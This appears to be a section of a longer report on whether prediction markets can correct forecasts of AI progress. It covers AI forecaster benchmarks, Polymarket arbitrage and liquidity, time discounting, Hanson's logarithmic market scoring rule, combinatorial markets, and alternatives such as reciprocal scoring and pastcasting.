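The investment firm Bridgewater built a forecasting system in which several language-model agents search the news separately and a supervising agent looks into their disagreements. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 322 prediction-market questions about politics, economics and technology, asking each question as of five different dates and excluding markets with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. The system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. Combining the two gave a better score than either alone, so the system had found some information that the price did not reflect.

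The system beat the market price on 76 questions from ForecastBench, scoring 0.075 against 0.097, but it was given the price with each question. Without the price, it scored 0.085.

A larger comparison, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, nearly all of them AI systems. On market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. An AI system called Cassi and the median of a group of superforecasters came closest to doing so. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. Without it, both were significantly more accurate than the price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), though the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions.

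The test compares the 442 forecasters with the price on the day their forecasts were due. Dominus describes this as the price they were shown, but they saw one from ten days earlier, which had a Brier score of 0.084 rather than 0.077, so the test was harder than Dominus suggests. The questions also come from four platforms, including Metaculus, where forecasters do not bet, so the result is not evidence for real-money trading alone.

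Seeing a market price can make an AI forecaster look more skilful than it is. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price and reports their accuracy on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. According to Dominus, the models typically scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it, but repeating the price unchanged would have scored 71. A planner choosing an agent for questions about 2035, which have no market price, should therefore look at how it does without one.

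Traders can also be confidently wrong. In early November 2026, prices on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* implied a 65.5% chance of a value between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion, and about an 8% chance of anything below $1.50 trillion. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* had mentioned a similar range, $1.5–2 trillion, in late October. But as noted earlier, Anthropic ended its first day of trading at $1.28 trillion. It had sold its shares at $83 each, which implies a value of about $1.1 trillion, based on figures in *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investment site.

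An arbitrageur could not have corrected this error. Buying a contract on every range cost $1.115 and could pay at most $1, while selling one on every range brought in 87 cents and could require paying out $1. By the day of the listing, when the issue price was public, traders in a separate market gave a 51% chance that the closing value would be $1.25–1.50 trillion.

### Contradictions that traders leave in place

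Contradictions persist even in popular markets. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched a year of Polymarket trades, ending in April 2025. About 7,000 of 17,200 yes/no questions offered at least one opportunity for arbitrage, and so did 662 of 1,578 markets with several outcomes. They estimate that traders made about $39.6 million from these contradictions:

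| Where the prices contradicted each other | Traders' profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on the same question | $10.6 million |
| Different outcomes in one market | $29.0 million |
| Separate markets with linked outcomes | $0.1 million |

(The estimate treats purchases made within about an hour of each other as one trade, so some of these traders may have taken a risk between the two purchases.)

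Planners are most concerned with contradictions between separate markets, because H and R would each have their own. Traders made very little from these. They first have to notice that two markets are linked, which is hard at scale. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 305 markets about the 2024 US elections, and it classed 1,576 of the 46,360 pairs as dependent. A formal check cut these to 374, and the researchers could confirm only 13 by hand. One pair was a market on who would win the popular vote and another on whether the popular vote winner would become president. When prices in such pairs did conflict, the available profit was at most about $100 on average.

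The 13 pairs also had to meet a strict definition, under which an outcome in one market settles an outcome in the other. Winning a swing state makes winning the presidency more likely but does not settle it, so those markets did not count. Most links between AI forecasts are looser in this way. H makes R (AI systems doing most of the research at some leading company by the end of 2029) more likely, but prices of 60 cents for H and 34 cents for R are consistent however badly traders have misjudged the link. To bet on the link, traders would need a contract on the combination of H and R or a conditional contract.

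### Which AI questions attract money?

Prediction markets have grown very large. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports $19.46 billion in trading in one week of September 2026, 80.5% of it on Kalshi. Americans bet $1.9 billion on the midterm elections, according to stol.it's *US-Amerikaner wetten 1,9 Mrd. US-Dollar auf Midterms*, which cites the Washington Post.

AI questions attract far less money, most of it on events a few weeks or months away. Data for the largest AI market in the next table come from Accrue's *which company has the best ai model end of january*. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI*, a column for The Information, gives a figure for bets on an OpenAI model. Data for two smaller markets come from Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*, a page of Polymarket statistics from June 2026.

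| Question | Money traded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which company has the best AI model at the end of January 2026? | $29.0 million | Accrue |
| Bets on OpenAI's latest model | Nearly $10 million | Drew |
| When will Anthropic go public? | $6 million by October 28 | CNA |
| What will Anthropic be worth when trading closes? | About $3 million by October 28 | CNA |
| Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June 2026? | $1.82 million by mid-June | Struct |
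| Will OpenAI announce by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI? | $78,000 by mid-June | Struct |

Kalshi also took bets on which bank would lead Anthropic's offering. All of these questions are about what companies will do, or how they will rank, within about a year. The AGI question is the closest to a question about a distant level of capability, but it resolves on an announcement. Neither long-range threshold forecasts, such as the chance of a 1,000-hour time horizon by 2030, nor conditional forecasts, such as R given H, seem to have a real-money market of any size.

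The amount traded is a poor guide to how much information a price contains. More than a quarter of the $29.0 million traded was on Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, which did not win. The amount a trader can buy or sell near the current price is a better guide. The AGI market had 504 traders but only $9,139 of liquidity, so someone with excellent information could have made only a few thousand dollars from it.

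The gap between buying and selling prices also lets small errors persist. In the market on Anthropic's valuation, a trader could buy "yes" on the leading range for 68.3 cents and, judging by the price of "no", sell it for 62.7 cents. A trader who put the probability between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to trade. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured such gaps in 600 Polymarket markets, mostly about cryptocurrency and sport. For contracts near 50 cents, each price was typically 2% or 4% away from the midpoint (Dubach gives both figures), or one to two cents. For contracts below 10 cents, the distance was 13–18%. Prices for unlikely events, such as catastrophes, can therefore be wrong by a larger proportion before traders can profit from correcting them.

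### Why distant questions have few traders

Traders have to pay up front and wait. At 4% interest, a certain $1 in nine years is worth 1 ÷ 1.04⁹, or about 70 cents, today. Suppose everybody agrees that an event has a 50% chance of happening by 2035. A "yes" contract is then worth about 35 cents to someone who will hold it to the end, and so is a "no". But the platform issues the two as a pair for $1, so their prices must add up to about $1. If "yes" costs 60 cents and "no" costs 40, both are too expensive, and nobody corrects the price. The same is true whenever "yes" costs between 35 and 65 cents. For a question that resolves in one year, the range is only 48 to 52 cents. (Traders who expect others to come round soon could sell early at a profit, so real prices may stray less than this.)

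Real market prices reflect the cost of waiting for a payout. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, "no" cost about 96 cents. A buyer would earn about 4.2%, but only after tying up the money for most of the year. Across many nearly certain contracts, they estimate that traders required an average return of 3.1% to 6.9% a year, depending on the method. At those rates, $1 paid in nine years would be worth 55 to 76 cents today, although the contracts they studied were much shorter.

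Adjusting for this discount removed 48–88% of the tendency for nearly certain contracts to be priced further below their true value the longer they had to run, but it made little difference to overall accuracy. For contracts with more than 180 days left, the Brier score improved only from 0.107 to 0.106, still much worse than the 0.032 for contracts in their last 30 days. Distant events are harder to forecast mostly because more can happen before they resolve. These scores are also probably better than typical ones, because they come from markets where one side had become a strong favourite and stayed there.

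Disputes over how a question resolves can also make a market worse at correcting forecasts. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, and it becomes final after two hours if nobody objects. If someone objects and the dispute continues, holders of a digital token vote on it. Saguillo and colleagues note that large holders can influence the result. They mention a market that allowed only one winner for a chess championship that declared two. The January market on the best AI model would have settled a tie by alphabetical order. People have far more to argue about in a question about AGI or automated research, and a trader who expects a dispute will pay less for even a correct forecast.

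The people who know most may also be unable to trade. Drew reports that companies are rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Such rules protect companies and other traders, but they exclude people who have seen the next model. Independent experts can still bet, but they would have to spread their money over hundreds of thresholds and conditions, and each one needs its own buyers and sellers.

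Some outcomes would also make winning worthless. Nobody could collect on a "yes" contract on human extinction, so its price would be close to zero whatever traders believed. Less extreme questions have the same problem. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and in a fifth of the cases where it does, money becomes useless to the trader. A "yes" contract then has a 40% chance of paying out money the trader can use, while cash has a 90% chance of remaining useful. The trader would therefore pay at most 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 44 cents, for the contract, even if deposits earned full interest. A planner who read that price as a probability would underestimate the chance of AGI by about six percentage points.

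Conditional contracts make several of these problems worse. If the condition fails, traders get back money that was locked up for years and, as with void forecasts, earn nothing for being right about the link between the condition and the outcome.

### Interest and subsidised market makers

Platforms can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on deposits. Gebele and Matthes report that Polymarket pays 4% on selected long-running positions, while Kalshi pays a variable rate on the money behind open contracts. If the rate matched what traders could earn elsewhere, the 35-to-65-cent range in the example would shrink to almost nothing. Nearly certain contracts do trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but the platforms differ in other ways, so interest may not be the reason. Polymarket's programme could backfire, because a trader can collect the 4% without forecasting anything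 by holding both "yes" and "no".

Interest in a question doesn't guarantee that there is anyone to trade with. A platform or sponsor can pay people to offer trades at all times, and *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) cites two such Kalshi programmes, one for liquidity incentives and one for market makers. Hanson's solution was to have an algorithm take the other side of every trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that this is a subsidy with a known maximum cost. It is most useful when traders are scarce. Polymarket started with an automated market maker, then switched to matching traders' orders with one another.

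Hanson's version is the *logarithmic market scoring rule*. If the algorithm has sold qᵢ contracts on each outcome i, it keeps a running total

C = b × ln(Σ e^(qᵢ/b)),

and a trader pays the amount by which a purchase increases C. The current price of outcome i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) ÷ Σ e^(qⱼ/b).

These prices always add up to 1. The sponsor chooses b, the *liquidity parameter*. With a larger b, a purchase of the same size moves the price less.

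Suppose b is $100, the price of H starts at 50%, and a trader believes the probability is 60%. Buying 40.5 contracts moves the price to 60% and costs $22.31. The trader's net profit is 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) = $18.23 if H happens and 100 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = −$22.31 if it does not. This profit is b times the change in the logarithmic score, so traders who care only about expected profit do best by moving the price exactly to the probability they believe.

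The sponsor pays for the total improvement, however many people contribute. If one trader moves H from 50% to 60% and another from 60% to 80%, and H happens, the sponsor pays 100 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or $47. The most the sponsor can lose is 100 × ln(1 ÷ 0.5), or $69, if traders become certain of the right answer.

The incentive under that limit is also small. If 60% is the right probability, the trader's expected profit is $2.01. For the same ten-point correction to justify spending $1,000 on research, b would have to be about $50,000.

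### One market for every combination

A sponsor can apply the same rule to a whole joint distribution. In a *combinatorial market*, people trade on any combination of events or on one event given another, and the algorithm computes every price from the same set of probabilities. If the planner's forecasts for H, R and L (a licensing law by the end of 2030) are the opening prices, a trader who raises H from 60% to 80% also raises R from 34% to 42% and L from 20.2% to 22.6%. A trader who thinks the link from H to R is too weak can instead raise R given H from 50% to 70%, which leaves H at 60% and raises R to 46%.

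Prices in such a market cannot contradict each other, so traders can profit only by adding information or better judgement. They could correct the same forecasts that the planner derived from a few anchors. But a mistaken link between forecasts still spreads errors until somebody bets against it.

With 20 yes/no events there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If they all start out equally likely, the sponsor's largest loss is b × ln(2²⁰), about 13.9 times b. Twenty separate markets with the same b would have the same maximum loss, 20 × b × ln 2, so the sponsor gets all the conditional forecasts without a larger worst case. With b at $50,000, the limit is about $690,000. (Opening with the planner's own forecasts changes the limit. The loss could be greater if an outcome occurred that the planner had considered very unlikely.)

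Calculating the prices is harder, because the algorithm has to add up the probabilities of every combination of outcomes in which an event happens. A computer can do that for a million combinations, but 100 events have about 10³⁰. The general problem is *#P-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. But a Bayesian network makes the calculation manageable if each event depends directly on only a few others.

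A George Mason University team that included Hanson built two markets this way, DAGGRE for world events and SciCast for science and technology, with money from the US intelligence agencies' research funder. Participants traded points instead of dollars. They could change a forecast assuming a particular answer to another question, and the software updated related forecasts. The projects showed that a combinatorial market could run with thousands of participants and hundreds of questions, but not that people would keep correcting links between events a decade away. SciCast closed in 2015 when its funding ended.

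Real-money platforms now sell a simpler product, combination contracts, which pay only if several events all happen. ReadWrite attributes much of the recent growth in trading to them. Dividing the price of "H and R" by the price of H would give a forecast of R if H happens. But the gap between buying and selling prices matters more for this forecast than for either price alone. If traders can sell "H and R" at 28 cents and buy it at 32, and can sell H at 57 and buy it at 63, the conditional forecast could be anywhere from 44% to 56%.

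### Correcting forecasts without a market

Software can find contradictions between forecasts by applying the rules of probability, so a planner without a market loses little there. It is much harder to replace a trader who knows that everyone else is wrong, and most substitutes for a market do so only partly.

*Short-dated indicators* are related questions that resolve within months. They can expose a false belief about the current trend, even one that every expert shares. An early result also shifts weight towards the expert who forecast it better, as in the earlier example of two experts with different doubling times. If one of these questions has a liquid market, the planner can use the price as an anchor. But correct short-term forecasts won't reveal a mistake about the last step, such as whether a system with a very long time horizon can take over research.

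Asking the same panel repeatedly can show whether its members react sensibly to news, long before the main question resolves. If a forecast p changes over time, a forecaster who updates correctly should expect

total of squared changes = fall in p × (1 − p).

The right-hand side is the fall in the forecaster's own expected Brier score. Suppose a forecast for 2035 goes from 40% to 50%, 38%, 52% and 41%. The squared changes add up to 0.056, but p × (1 − p) has stayed at about 0.24. The forecaster has changed their mind a lot without becoming more certain. This can happen by chance on one question, but if it holds on average across many, the forecaster is overreacting. If forecasts keep moving in one direction, the panel may be reacting too slowly. This test can't detect a mistaken belief that no news has yet challenged.

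Another method, *reciprocal scoring*, rewards forecasters for predicting each other. Ezra Karger and others proposed it for questions that can't be resolved in time. Researchers divide forecasters into two groups and score each person on how close they come to the other group's median. This encourages careful work, because careless or eccentric answers will probably be far from that median, but it also encourages people to hide justified disagreement. Someone who believes 40% but expects the other group's median to be 10% will score best by answering 10%. Reciprocal scoring therefore discourages people from correcting a shared false belief, unless the other group is likely to discover the same evidence.

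*Chained forecasts* are another way to shorten the wait. Each year, researchers ask forecasters to predict what a panel will say a year later about an event in 2035, and only the last forecast is about the event itself. Someone who expects next year's evidence to raise the panel's forecast from 30% to 50% can earn a reward within a year, and bets on the answer would tie up money for one year instead of nine. But if every panel until 2034 will share the same mistake, a forecaster who recognises it will lose by saying so until the final year.

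Pastcasting can catch a bad method, such as a curve whose ranges are too narrow or an agent that exaggerates the links between events. The test must keep out later information, which is difficult when an agent can search the web. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the intended date. A harmless query such as "Google stock price analysis" could return an article that stated the later price. Even a test with no leaks covers only the past, so a method that did well on elections and interest rates could still fail if AI progress starts to speed itself up.

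Publishing the reasoning behind forecasts is the best substitute for a market when forecasters share a false belief, because one reader with a good argument can challenge the belief without betting money or waiting until 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the 23% rapid-progress figure because readers objected. It also publishes ForecastBench's data and scoring code, which allowed Dominus to check a puzzling result. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. ForecastBench rescales the index as new questions resolve, so scores from different months are not comparable, and the drop does not show that the superforecasters became less accurate.

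People may not read a published argument, however, and readers who share the author's assumptions may not question them. A planner can therefore pay someone who disagrees to attack the two or three anchors that affect the most forecasts, and publish the criticism alongside the numbers. At $1,000 a day, the maximum subsidy in the 20-event market would pay for 690 days of that work.
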